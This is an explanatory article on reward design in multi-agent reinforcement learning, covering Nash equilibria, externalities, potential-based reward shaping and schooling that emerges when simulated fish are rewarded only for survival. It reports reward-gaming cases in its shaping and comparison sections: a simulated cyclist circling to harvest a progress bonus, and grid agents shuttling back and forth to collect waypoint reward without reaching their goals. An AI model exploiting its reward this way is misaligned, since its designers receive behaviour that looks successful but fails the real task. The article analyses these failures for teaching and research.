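# Individual reward terms and unintended group outcomes in multi-agent learning

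## Learning agents, individual rewards and group goals

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019) trained simulated fish this way in *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each fish gained one point for every time step it stayed alive and lost 1,000 points when a predator caught it. The fish formed a school even though the reward had no term for staying near other fish.

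Patterns like this can arise wherever each agent learns from its own reward. A designer writes a bonus or penalty with one agent in mind, but when many agents learn under it together, the group can settle into behavior that the designer did not specify and may not want. Explaining such outcomes requires a few ideas from reinforcement learning and game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

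### Policies, returns and Markov games

An agent acts by a policy, written π: a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. After every action the agent receives a number, its reward. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the expected return, where the return is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook of the field, give two equivalent readings of γ. Either the run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, or a reward t steps away simply carries the weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.95, one point per step for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 points. The fish had γ = 0.999999, so a point 10,000 steps ahead, at the far end of the longest permitted run, still counted for about 99% of a point now. The discount factor belongs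 to the statement of the problem, and changing it can change which policy is best.

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It has five ingredients:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n
- a set of states s that the environment can be in
- a set of actions for each agent
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the agents together take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s
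- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′) for each agent i.

At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, the environment moves to its next state, and each agent receives its own reward. Because T and every Rᵢ depend on the joint action, agent i's expected return depends on every agent's policy and is written below as Uᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ). In many experiments, the agents observe only part of the state. In one, for example, each fish observed the predator and a few of its nearest neighbours.

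### Individual rewards, shared rewards and the group objective

Albrecht and colleagues describe a warehouse with a hundred robots. Under an individual reward, a robot earns a bonus when it completes an order itself. Under a shared reward, all hundred robots earn the same bonus whenever any of them completes an order.

Either kind can serve as a base to which the designer adds further terms, a practice known as reward shaping. Mannion, Duggan and Howley, in *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, write the result as R′ = R + F, where R is the base reward and F the added term: a charge for each move, say, or a small bonus for approaching a shelf. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, use a version with one term per agent. In their experiments on Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where agents prepare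 and deliver dishes together, agent i learns from

r̃ᵢ = r_team + λfᵢ

where r_team is the same for everyone, fᵢ is particular to agent i, and λ sets the weight of the addition. They train agents on r̃ᵢ but compare candidate rewards by the discounted sum of r_team alone.

That separation between what agents learn from and what the designer scores matters throughout. The group objective, written G, is the measure of the whole group's behaviour that the designer cares about. One common choice is welfare, the sum of all the agents' expected returns, but G can also include things that no agent's reward contains. A warehouse manager may care about orders shipped per hour and about a clear fire exit, and the robots' rewards may cover only the orders. (Mannion and colleagues use the letter G for a reward that every agent receives. Here it is a measure, whether or not any agent learns from it.)

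### Equilibrium, externality and dilemma in one table

A Markov game with one state and one step reduces to a table of payoffs. The numbers below are the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from Albrecht and colleagues, applied here to two delivery robots that meet at a narrow corridor. Each robot can yield or push in, and the payoffs are minutes lost, with robot 1's listed first.

| | Robot 2 yields | Robot 2 pushes in |
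|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 yields** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Robot 1 pushes in** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In symbols, Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ, where π₋ᵢ is the other agents' policies. We can find the equilibria among the four cells by checking, for each cell, whether either robot would gain by switching alone.

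- Both yield (−1, −1). If robot 1 pushes in instead, its loss falls from 1 minute to 0. This cell is not an equilibrium.
- Robot 1 yields, robot 2 pushes in (−5, 0). Robot 1 can cut its loss from 5 to 3 by pushing in too. Not an equilibrium.
- Robot 1 pushes in, robot 2 yields (0, −5). Now robot 2 can make the same saving. Not an equilibrium.
- Both push in (−3, −3). Whichever robot switches to yielding loses 5 minutes instead of 3, so neither gains by switching. This is the only Nash equilibrium.

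An externality is an effect of one agent's action on others that is not included in the agent's own reward. If robot 2 yields, robot 1 saves 1 minute by pushing in instead of yielding, but robot 2 loses 4 minutes as a result. If robot 2 pushes in, the same switch saves robot 1 2 minutes, and robot 2 loses 3. In both cases robot 2 loses more time than robot 1 saves, and robot 1's payoff does not include that loss.

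The table also shows a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent's best choice leaves all of them worse off than another joint choice would. Each robot does better by pushing in, whatever the other does. But when both push in, they lose a combined six minutes, the highest total in the table, whereas they would lose only two if both yielded.

The equilibrium test also works in a full Markov game, but it takes more computation. Albrecht and colleagues suggest holding all policies but one fixed, computing the remaining agent's best reply with a single-agent method, and repeating this for every agent. If any agent's return rises, the policies were not an equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, some much better for everyone than others, and equilibrium selection is the question of which one a learning process ends in.

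### Learning while others learn

An agent that learns alone faces an environment with fixed rules, but one that learns among other learners must also predict their changing behaviour. The probability that its action leads to a given next state is an average over the other agents' possible actions, weighted by their policies. This probability changes when those policies change, even though T stays the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

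In the corridor example, let p be the probability that robot 2 yields. Robot 1's expected reward is 4p − 5 for yielding and 3p − 3 for pushing in. Early in training, when p = 0.9, yielding is worth −1.4. Later, when robot 2 has learned to push in and p = 0.2, yielding is worth −4.2. Robot 1's earlier estimate was correct when made but is now much too high, and robot 2's estimates become outdated in the same way.

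This undermines the convergence guarantees of single-agent methods. According to Albrecht and colleagues, existing convergence proofs for several learners cover only restricted kinds of game. They also report an analysis of an idealised learning rule on games of the Prisoner's Dilemma type, in which two learners can fluctuate chaotically without settling and receive higher average rewards than they would at the equilibrium. An equilibrium is therefore a possible end point of learning, and whether a particular training run reached it needs to be checked.

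Researchers commonly train groups with individual rewards in one of three ways.

**Independent learners** each run a single-agent algorithm on their own observations, actions and rewards, and treat the other agents as part of the environment. A single central controller quickly becomes unwieldy as agents are added, because it must choose among their joint actions. Three robots with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and five have 7,776.

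**Parameter sharing** means that all agents run copies of one policy network, which is trained on every agent's experience. Training usually takes less data, but all the agents have the same policy. Albrecht and colleagues give a simple example where this fails. Two agents earn a reward only if they go to different landmarks, so the best plan needs two different policies. Adding each agent's number to its observations allows different behaviour in principle, but may not be enough in practice.

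In one training method, a single agent learns while the rest of the group follows a frozen policy, which is periodically replaced with the learner's. Hahn and colleagues trained one fish in a group of ten and copied its network to the others after each episode. Because the other agents' policies don't change within an episode, the learner's environment is stationary during that time. If the learner's policy is a best response to the group and copying it to the others changes nothing, the group is at a Nash equilibrium in which every agent follows the same policy.

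Agents that share a policy can still have different interests. This can happen when the same network controls both corridor robots and is trained on their individual payoffs. The usual update for robot 1 compares yielding with pushing in while holding robot 2's behaviour fixed, and it favours pushing in. The same is true of the update for robot 2. Two identical robots that do not randomise can only end up both yielding or both pushing in, and training still leads them to both push in, which is the worse outcome.

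### Why designers add individual terms

If individual rewards carry this risk, the obvious remedy is to give every agent only G, but doing so has two practical difficulties.

Team rewards are often sparse and late. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives the example of a soccer player that receives credit or punishment only after a goal. Learning is slow because many earlier actions could have led to the goal.

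When agents share a reward, it is also hard to tell which of them contributed to it. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with three foraging robots that all try to lift an item at once. Two of them are strong enough to lift it together and the third adds nothing, but all three receive +1, so the third robot's useless action is reinforced as much as the other robots' actions. The credit assignment problem is to work out which past actions, by which agents, produced a reward.

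*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) describes a dilemma in choosing between shared and individual rewards. Le and Ta tested both on two versions of a foraging task, using the same learning algorithm. The shared reward led to cooperation in both versions, but its learning signal is noisy, and the noise grows with the number of agents. Agents can learn faster from individual rewards, especially in large groups, but may perform poorly when the task requires cooperation.

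In their notation, Jᵢ is the expected return of agent i, and the team's objective is the sum J₁ + … + Jₙ. To improve that sum, agent j should adjust its policy according to its effect on every Jᵢ. The problem arises when agent j learns from its individual reward, because it then accounts only for its effect on Jⱼ and treats its effects on the other agents' returns as zero. Those ignored effects are the externalities in the corridor table.

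Designers therefore compromise by adding individual terms that arrive early and respond to what one agent did. Some of these terms, such as potential-based shaping and difference rewards, come with guarantees. Potential-based shaping adds the discounted change in a function of the state, which leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. A difference reward gives each agent the difference between G and what G would have been without that agent. Most hand-written bonuses have no guarantee. Urgun and Gungor warn that badly specified terms lead agents to hoard resources or concentrate on favoured subtasks, which in kitchen tasks causes blocked corridors and failed handovers. They offer this as motivation for their method and do not measure how often it happens. In the position paper *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that language models should take over the writing of rewards.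 They add that hand-tuned weights for balancing individual and collective incentives often fail once the mix of agents changes, but they also present no experiment on this.

### Unrewarded and unwanted patterns

A group pattern is unrewarded if no term in any agent's reward refers to it, and unwanted if it makes G worse. Reading the reward function is enough to tell whether a pattern is unrewarded, but telling whether it is unwanted requires knowing what the designer cares about.

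A group outcome can be rewarded or unrewarded, and wanted or unwanted, and all four combinations occur. Hahn and colleagues describe earlier work by Morihiro and others in which a simulated animal earned a reward for keeping its distance to a neighbour within set limits. The resulting flock was rewarded and wanted. If agents in a kitchen get a bonus for each item they pick up, hoarding is rewarded but unwanted, because the bonus rewards the harmful act itself. A blocked corridor in the same kitchen is unrewarded and usually unwanted. No reward term covers corridors, and the jam happens because several agents are each pursuing something else.

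The fish were not rewarded for schooling, but the reward still explains why they did it. They were rewarded for staying alive, and staying near others tended to prolong a fish's life because several fish close together could distract the simulated predator. The experimenters had set out to see whether rewarding survival alone would produce schooling, and were pleased when it did. The result is less favourable if G is the survival of the fish. In a follow-up with the same simulation, *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms*, Hahn, Phan and colleagues found that fish lived longer on average when all of them turned away from the predator and ignored one another.

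## Reward terms that leave the game unchanged and reward terms that change it

Hahn and colleagues' fish learned from a survival reward alone. More often, designers start with a reward that describes the task and add a term so that the agents learn the same behaviour sooner. The added term can also increase the reward for some other behaviour.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and added a bonus for progress toward it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus on every lap, as Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced such failures to the form of the added reward and proved which form avoids them.

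### Rewards that cancel over a run

Their method begins with a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of its base reward, the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With discounting, the added rewards of a whole run sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

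The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The two γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, and so on along the run. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer makes that term zero by setting Φ = 0 in every end state. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the run's starting state.

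For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent passes through states with potentials 1, 4, 2 and 0, in that order. Its added rewards are 2.6, −2.2 and −2. Their discounted sum is 2.6 − 1.98 − 1.62 = −1, which is minus the potential of the first state. Any other route from that state to an end state also gives −1.

The added term therefore lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. With this term, a cyclist could still gain reward on individual steps of a lap but could not increase the total by riding in circles.

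Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that potential differences are the only added rewards of this kind that are safe in every environment. Another term may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to know enough about that environment to be sure.

### From one learner to many

When several agents learn, there is no single best policy to preserve, so the corresponding result concerns Nash equilibria. Suppose each agent i has its own potential Φᵢ. For any combination of policies, the cancellation changes agent i's expected return from Uᵢ to Uᵢ − Φᵢ(s₀). Because Φᵢ(s₀) is the same whichever policy agent i chooses, its gain from switching policies doesn't change. The game therefore has the same Nash equilibria with or without the added terms.

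Lu and colleagues proved this for general-sum games, in which one agent's gain need not be another's loss. While their paper was under review, Devlin and Kudenko published a proof in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). Only Lu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added term that is not a potential difference changes the equilibria of at least one game.

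Their proof constructs such a game from three states. Player 1 can go from state 1 to state 3 directly or through state 2, and the other players' actions have no effect. If the added term is not a potential difference, player 1 can collect different totals from it on the two routes. Suppose the detour earns 2 points more from the added term, while the base reward is 1 point for the direct route and 0 for the detour. Player 1 then goes directly without the added term but takes the detour with it, because the detour's combined reward is 1 point higher.

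Potential-based terms preserve a game's equilibria, including the bad ones. In the corridor game of the previous section, such a term changes a robot's payoff by the same number in all four cells of the table, so pushing in still beats yielding and both robots still lose three minutes.

The designer has to change the game to escape that outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent receives the sum of both agents' rewards. With this change, each robot in the corridor would receive −2 if both yield, −5 if only one does and −6 if neither does. Yielding would then be better whatever the other robot does, so the only equilibrium would be for both to yield.

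The result changes if only robot 1 receives the sum. Robot 2 still pushes in, but robot 1 now prefers to yield, because −5 is better than −6. Robot 1 loses five minutes and robot 2 loses none. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a study of language models playing repeated games, reports a similar shift. When one agent alone received the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium became one in which that agent cooperated and its opponent defected.

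### Conditions that are easy to break

The cancellation works only if the shaping term and the learning algorithm use the same γ. If the shaping term uses a different value, γ_F, each visit to a state s after the first time step adds an amount proportional to (γ_F − γ)Φ(s) to the return. The agent can then gain by staying in states with high potential.

Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) had such a mismatch in *SAT-MARL*. Their simulated factory agents carried items between machines, and most of them learned with γ = 0.95 while the shaping used 1.0. Ritz and colleagues noted the mismatch but judged its practical effect negligible in their factory, citing a further test in which both values were 1.0. Unlike ordinary shaping, their design also turned both task rewards and penalties into potential differences and kept no separate base reward. If every condition of the theorem holds, potential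 differences alone give all policies the same return, so a designer needs some base reward outside the potential for the agents to learn from.

The potential should also be zero at every end state. If a run can finish in several places and one of them keeps a potential of 10, an agent that finishes there after T steps receives an extra 10γᵀ. With γ = 0.95 and T = 10, that is about 6 points, which may be enough to make a robot prefer the wrong exit. Bahrpeyma adds that when a program learns the potential, the designer must explicitly set it to zero at end states, because learning won't necessarily do so.

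Finally, each Φᵢ must be a function of the state. A bonus that depends on what another agent has just done generally does not cancel and can change which actions are best replies.

### Survival bonuses and movement penalties

Most hand-written bonuses and penalties are not potential differences. Take a survival bonus of c points for every step that an agent stays alive. To write it as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), let

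Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every living state, and Φ = 0 at death.

A step from one living state to another then pays

−γc/(1 − γ) + c/(1 − γ) = c

as the bonus should. But the step from life to death pays

γ × 0 + c/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ)

which is exactly the value of collecting c points per step for ever. An agent that dies receives at once everything that it would have earned by living, so the incentive to survive disappears. If the agent can return to living states that it has visited before, no other potential pays c on every living step.

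The fish received one point per step, with a discount factor of 0.999999. For that reward to leave the game unchanged, a fish would have to gain a million points when it died, but it lost 1,000. Hahn and colleagues did not need to meet this condition, because survival was the task itself and there was no earlier reward to preserve.

The same bonus can do harm in another task. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery that ends its run, and γ = 0.95. The robot makes the delivery if there is no survival bonus. If it also earns one point for every step that the run continues, never delivering is the better policy because it earns a discounted total of 20 points. The potential-based version would also pay 20 extra points on delivery, so delivering would again be worth 10 points more than never delivering.

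A movement penalty fails because of loops. Let every move cost m points and let waiting cost nothing. One robot drives once around a shelf and returns to its starting point after k steps, while another waits at the same starting point for k steps. Both began in the same state and ended in the same state at the same time, so a potential-based term would have to give them the same total, (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s₀). The movement penalty charges the first robot

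m(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹)

and the second nothing. For a four-step loop with m = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the difference is about 0.37 points. Without discounting the argument is shorter still: potential differences around any loop sum to zero, and the penalties sum to km.

A potential equal to minus the distance to the goal avoids this. Its term subtracts roughly as much reward for moving away as it adds for moving closer, so the base reward still determines whether driving or waiting is better. If the designer wants to penalise movement because energy costs money, the penalty belongs in the base reward, and the agents will learn behaviour suited to a world where moving is expensive.

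### Which equilibrium the learners reach

Even a correct potential does not determine where learning ends. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters separately choose whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

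It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, since a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, since a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then has an expected reward of 4p, and hunting hare has a reward of 3, so stag is the better choice only if p is greater than 3/4.

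Two learners that start by choosing at random face p = 0.5, where stag is worth 2. Each moves towards hare, which lowers p for the other, and they settle on 3 points each when they could have had 4. In the baseline runs of an iterated stag hunt, with different payoffs, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* found both agents hunting hare at the end of 90% of runs. The agents earned 1.30 per step on average. When one of the two was trained to influence how the other learned, all runs ended in stag and both agents earned about 3.96. (The shaping in that title refers to this influence on another learner. The experiment did not add a potential-based term.)

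A potential can influence which equilibrium is chosen because it affects a learner's early estimates. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action a in each state s, and corrects the estimates after every step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) compares two such learners. One receives the shaping term and starts with all its estimates at zero, while the other receives no shaping term and starts with all its estimates for state s at the potential Φ(s).

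Given the same experience, a learner shaped by a potential Φ and an unshaped learner whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) make the same corrections at every step. The shaped learner's estimates stay lower by Φ(s) for every action in a state, so the two behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates. Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents. It holds for tables of estimates but does not carry over automatically to neural networks, and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls its conditions unrealistically strict. When those conditions hold, a potential works like a set of initial estimates that experience later corrects.

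The stag hunt table has only one state, so a potential shifts the estimates for stag and hare by the same amount and cannot favour either. But suppose each hunter first walks to the forest, where the stags are, or to the field, where the hares are, and hunts on arrival. The designer assigns a potential of 5 to a hunter being in the forest. Ignoring discounting, this is the same as starting that hunter's estimate for being there at 5. Both hunters will tend to go to the forest early in training. If they arrive together often enough, the estimate falls towards 4, which is still more than a hare is worth, and they keep hunting stag.

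If the designer puts the 5 on the field instead, the hunters go there first. Their estimate of the field's value falls to 3, and a hunter who tries the forest alone gets nothing. Both versions have the same equilibria as the unshaped hunt.

An experiment by Mannion and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They trained 100 simulated tourists to choose among five sections of a beach. The group had two objectives, which were to fill sections close to their capacity and to achieve a balanced mix of two types of tourist. There were far more tourists than places, so a good solution crowds most of them into one section and leaves the others uncrowded. Mannion and colleagues scored each method by the quality and variety of its best compromises between the objectives, with 3.35 as a perfect score. Tourists that learned from the group's score alone reached 2.16. Although the theorem covers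 both of the potentials they tested, one that favoured the middle section raised the result to 2.85, and one that spread the tourists evenly lowered it to 1.97.

In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) object to potential-based shaping because it leaves the equilibria unchanged and does not guarantee that agents reach a more efficient one. They instead deliberately change the rewards in ways that can remove a bad equilibrium, for instance by charging a toll on a congested road. Their program, which they applied to as many as 2,000 agents, tries a modification on simulated learners, measures the result against the designer's objective and adjusts the modification. The designer need not know in advance how the system's performance is calculated, but must know what the agents are pursuing, because the simulated learners represent the real ones.

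### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) compared potential-based shaping with a learned reward and with no shaping. Their agents had to reach one goal after another on a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles. Agents earned a base reward of 0.01 points for each waypoint they reached on a precomputed path, but received it in a lump every 20 steps, which made learning harder. The potential was based on the number of grid steps to the goal.

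ARMS, the learned reward, is the output of a neural network. The network compares pairs of short stretches of behaviour and learns to rank them as the base reward does. During training, agents receive this output at every step instead of the base reward. The table gives the base reward collected by the end of training, before any lumping, averaged over ten runs with independent learners.

| Agents | No shaping | Potential-based | Learned reward (ARMS) |
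|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

The potential raised the reward by 27% with 8 agents, by 8% with 16 and by 5% with 32. Even the largest of these gains was smaller than the standard deviation of 344 points among the unshaped runs with 8 agents. With 16 agents and rewards every 10 steps, the potential made no real difference (1,601 against 1,619). It helped somewhat more with rewards every 30 steps (905 against 763). The learned reward did far better in every comparison where rewards were delayed, but it gave no advantage when the agents received the base reward without delay.

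But the agents with the highest scores hardly ever reached their goals. Abboud and Gal counted arrivals per time step, summed over all agents. Under the exploration setting used for the table, 8 independent learners trained with ARMS scored 0.002, or about half an arrival for the whole group in a 256-step run. The agents had learned to move back and forth and collect the waypoint reward about half the time. Like the cyclist's bonus, this base reward is added when an agent makes progress but isn't subtracted when it retreats, so agents can accumulate reward by looping. A learned reward that ranks behaviour exactly as the base reward does will have the same flaw.

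Stronger exploration raised arrivals to 0.034 per step with 8 agents and to 0.118 with 32, or about 30 in a run. On 50 new maps, 32 agents trained this way with ARMS had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 for potential-based shaping and 7.8 for no shaping. However, Abboud and Gal list arrivals only for ARMS, so the figures do not show by how much it beat the other two at the actual task.

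ARMS is also supported by a theorem, though a narrower one than the theorem for potentials. If the environment and the other agents' policies involve no chance, a new reward that ranks all possible runs in the same order as the old one leaves each agent's best replies unchanged. The stag hunt shows why chance matters. Reducing the value of a hare from 3 to 1 doesn't change how each hunter ranks the outcomes (from worst to best, stag alone, hare, shared stag). But hunting stag is now the better choice if the partner does so more than a quarter of the time. Two hunters who start by choosing at random would therefore move towards stag instead of hare.

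A potential may not help even a single learner. Müller and Kudenko's *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the potential that should be ideal, the true value of each state, on a 25-by-25 grid. With this potential, a best action earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns a negative one. If all estimates start at zero, an agent cannot tell an action it has tried and found best from one it has never tried. Starting the estimates slightly below zero solves this, because the estimate for a best action then rises above the rest. Bahrpeyma's survey also cites work by Gupta and others, who found settings where potential-based shaping made learning substantially worse.

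Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sought a better potential using a model that compares images with text. They drew each state of a simulated football match as an image and measured how closely it matched a sentence such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". This similarity served as Φ, which was set to zero at the end of a match. They report a higher win rate and play closer to human ideas of the game. The method expresses the desired group behaviour through a potential instead of rewarding it directly, so it cannot make the team keep to those tactics if they are not part of an equilibrium of the original game.

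### Potentials that change during training

In that football system, a second model switches between several potentials as training proceeds. Many recent methods revise their shaping in some such way, and the guarantee then depends on details of timing. If Φₖ is the potential at step k, the added reward has to be

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

so that the amount for arriving in a state cancels against the amount for leaving it one step later. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that terms of this form still leave the equilibria alone.

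Designers often fade out the shaping by multiplying the whole term by a weight wₖ that falls during training. This leaves a bonus of (wₖ₋₁ − wₖ)Φ(s), because the amount for arriving in a state is multiplied by the old weight and the amount for leaving it by the new one. To avoid this, the weight has to go inside the potential, which makes the shaping term γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s).

Stored experience causes a similar problem. Many algorithms keep old steps in memory and learn from them repeatedly. Updating only the arrival half of a stored reward breaks the cancellation, according to Bahrpeyma. Recomputing both halves with the current potential preserves the cancellation, but the agents then face a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem does not establish how learning behaves across them.

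One published guarantee of this kind turned out to be false. In 2015, Harutyunyan and others proposed turning any advice into a changing potential by learning a value function from it. Bahrpeyma reports that Behboudian and others later showed, in theory and in experiments, that the method can change the best policy, and that correcting it removed much of its benefit. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for robot teams that uses estimates of each agent's contribution as a potential, still cites the 2015 result in support of its safety. It also cites the 2012 theorem, and its formula has the paired form and the zero at the end, so its guarantee may not depend on the refuted claim.

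Bahrpeyma classified 21 methods that revise an added reward during training. Six had an exact guarantee that the best policies stay the same, but none of those six based the added reward on how well the agents performed. The sample is not exhaustive, and the mathematics does not rule out a method that does both. However, a program that searches for any added reward that improves performance is not guided toward a potential difference unless its designer restricts it to that form.

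Bahrpeyma warns that with several agents, an apparent gain in learning speed may come from having changed the game. Arbitrary terms for individual agents can encourage free-riding or stabilise bad conventions, and a rising learning curve does not reveal this. A designer can check by running the equilibrium test on the trained agents with only the base rewards. If any agent can gain by switching, the agents have not reached an equilibrium of the original game. Even if they pass, the added term may have led them to a worse equilibrium than they would have reached without it, so the designer also needs to measure G.

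Some methods are openly designed to change the game. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) replaces a game with a similar one in which a single function rises whenever any agent improves its own payoff. Game theorists also call this function a potential, but it ranks joint actions rather than states. Agents learned quickly in the substitute game, but their average reward could fall. The paper suggests using the substitute only at the start of training and then restoring the original rewards. The agents would then begin the original game with the policies they learned in the substitute, and in a game like the stag hunt, those starting policies can determine which equilibrium they reach.

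## Survival bonuses and the formation of flocks

A survival bonus depends only on whether the individual agent stays alive. In several experiments, agents trained on such a bonus, or on a penalty for capture, still formed flocks. Biologists had an explanation for this kind of grouping decades before such experiments. It also shows how animals can crowd together for safety without making the group as a whole any safer.

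### The selfish herd

The biologist W. D. Hamilton set out the explanation in *Geometry for the Selfish Herd* (1971). Evilutionary Biologist's *This Week's Citation Classic* (2007) reprints its opening example, in which frogs sit around the rim of a circular pond while a water snake prepares to surface and snatch the nearest one. Each frog has what Hamilton called a domain of danger, the stretch of rim closer to it than to any other frog. If the snake is equally likely to appear beside any point on the rim, a frog's risk equals the fraction of the rim in its domain.

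A domain reaches halfway to the next frog on either side. Suppose ten frogs sit 10 cm apart on a rim of 100 cm, so that each has a domain of 10 cm and a risk of 10%. One frog jumps into the middle of a gap on the far side of the pond. Its new neighbours are each 5 cm away, so its domain shrinks to 5 cm and its risk falls to 5%. The new neighbours' risk also falls, to 7.5% each. But the two frogs it left behind have a gap of 20 cm between them, and their risk rises to 15% each. The other five frogs stay at 10%. The risks still add up to 100%, because the snake takes exactly one frog wherever they sit.

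The jump has an externality, since part of the danger that the frog escapes falls on the neighbours it left. Every frog has the same incentive to jump, and Hamilton concluded that if they keep moving they will "quickly collect in heaps". If G is the number of frogs that survive, forming heaps does not change it. If jumping also uses energy, the frogs are on average worse off than if they had all stayed put.

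On open ground the domain is an area instead of a length. In *Dynamics and risk sharing in groups of selfish individuals*, Monter, Heuthe and colleagues (2023) trained simulated animals to reduce this area, and they describe how dense groups form when each animal tries to shrink its own domain. Hamilton argued against the view that grouping evolved because it benefits the population or the species. In passages quoted in Science 2.0's *WD Hamilton selfish herds and other biological oddities*, he accepted that some animals defend themselves jointly, but his models produced herds without joint defence.

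Evidence from real animals partly supports the argument. *Both prey and predator features predict the individual predation risk*, a study of schooling fish, found that predators were more likely to target fish with larger domains of danger, as Hamilton's model predicts. But fish near the centre of the school were at greater risk than fish at the edge, which does not fit the usual view that the centre is safe.

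Grouping can also protect an animal wherever it is in the group. A predator that takes one animal at a time is less likely to take any particular member of a large group. *Selfish herd effects in aggregated caterpillars and their interaction with warning signals* calls this the dilution effect and distinguishes it from the advantage of a good position. The simulated fish depended mainly on dilution.

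### Fish that learned to school

In the 2019 simulation by Hahn and colleagues, the dilution came from the predator's programming. The predator swims towards the nearest fish, but if several are within a certain distance, it picks one of them at random and follows it for a while. A fish alone within that distance is certain to be the target, but the probability falls to one half if one other fish is there and to one fifth if there are four others.

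The fish and the predator move in a square of 40 by 40 units whose opposite edges join, so a fish that leaves on the right reappears on the left. Fish can pass through one another, and each controls only how sharply it turns. The predator normally swims at the same speed as the fish and could never catch one that swam directly away, so it makes occasional bursts of speed. When it catches a fish, a new one appears at a random position to keep the number of fish constant.

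A fish earns 1 point for each step it stays alive and loses 1,000 points when the predator catches it. With almost no discounting, a fish caught after t steps has a total of about t − 1,000 points. Because the penalty is the same whenever capture occurs, one policy is better than another only if it keeps the fish alive longer, unless the fish has a real chance of reaching the 10,000-step limit. This reward is not potential-based, so it helps determine which behaviours are equilibria.

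Hahn and colleagues compared the trained fish with Boids, a flocking program that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each simulated animal in Boids follows three rules: match the average heading of its neighbours, steer towards their average position, and avoid crowding them. Hahn and colleagues added a force that pushed the animals away from the predator and adjusted the weights of all four influences to make the animals survive longer.

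The trained fish formed about as many groups as Boids, and the groups were about the same size. This was true for two learning algorithms, one that chose among five turning angles and one that could choose any angle. The second tended to produce one large, dense group. Boids were better aligned than the fish trained with either algorithm, because the fish tended to quiver as they swam.

Fish can end up side by side only because they are all fleeing in the same direction. To check for this, Hahn and colleagues held the predator in one place. The fish still gathered, as far from it as possible, and circled one another. But this is weak evidence that they sought company, because a square with joined edges has a single point farthest from a stationary predator, and fish that only maximised their distance would also meet there.

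Yet the trained fish did not live as long as fish following TurnAway, a hand-written policy in which each fish turns directly away from the predator and ignores the other fish. The predator also caught fewer of the TurnAway fish per step. Training did not produce this policy even though it earned a higher reward.

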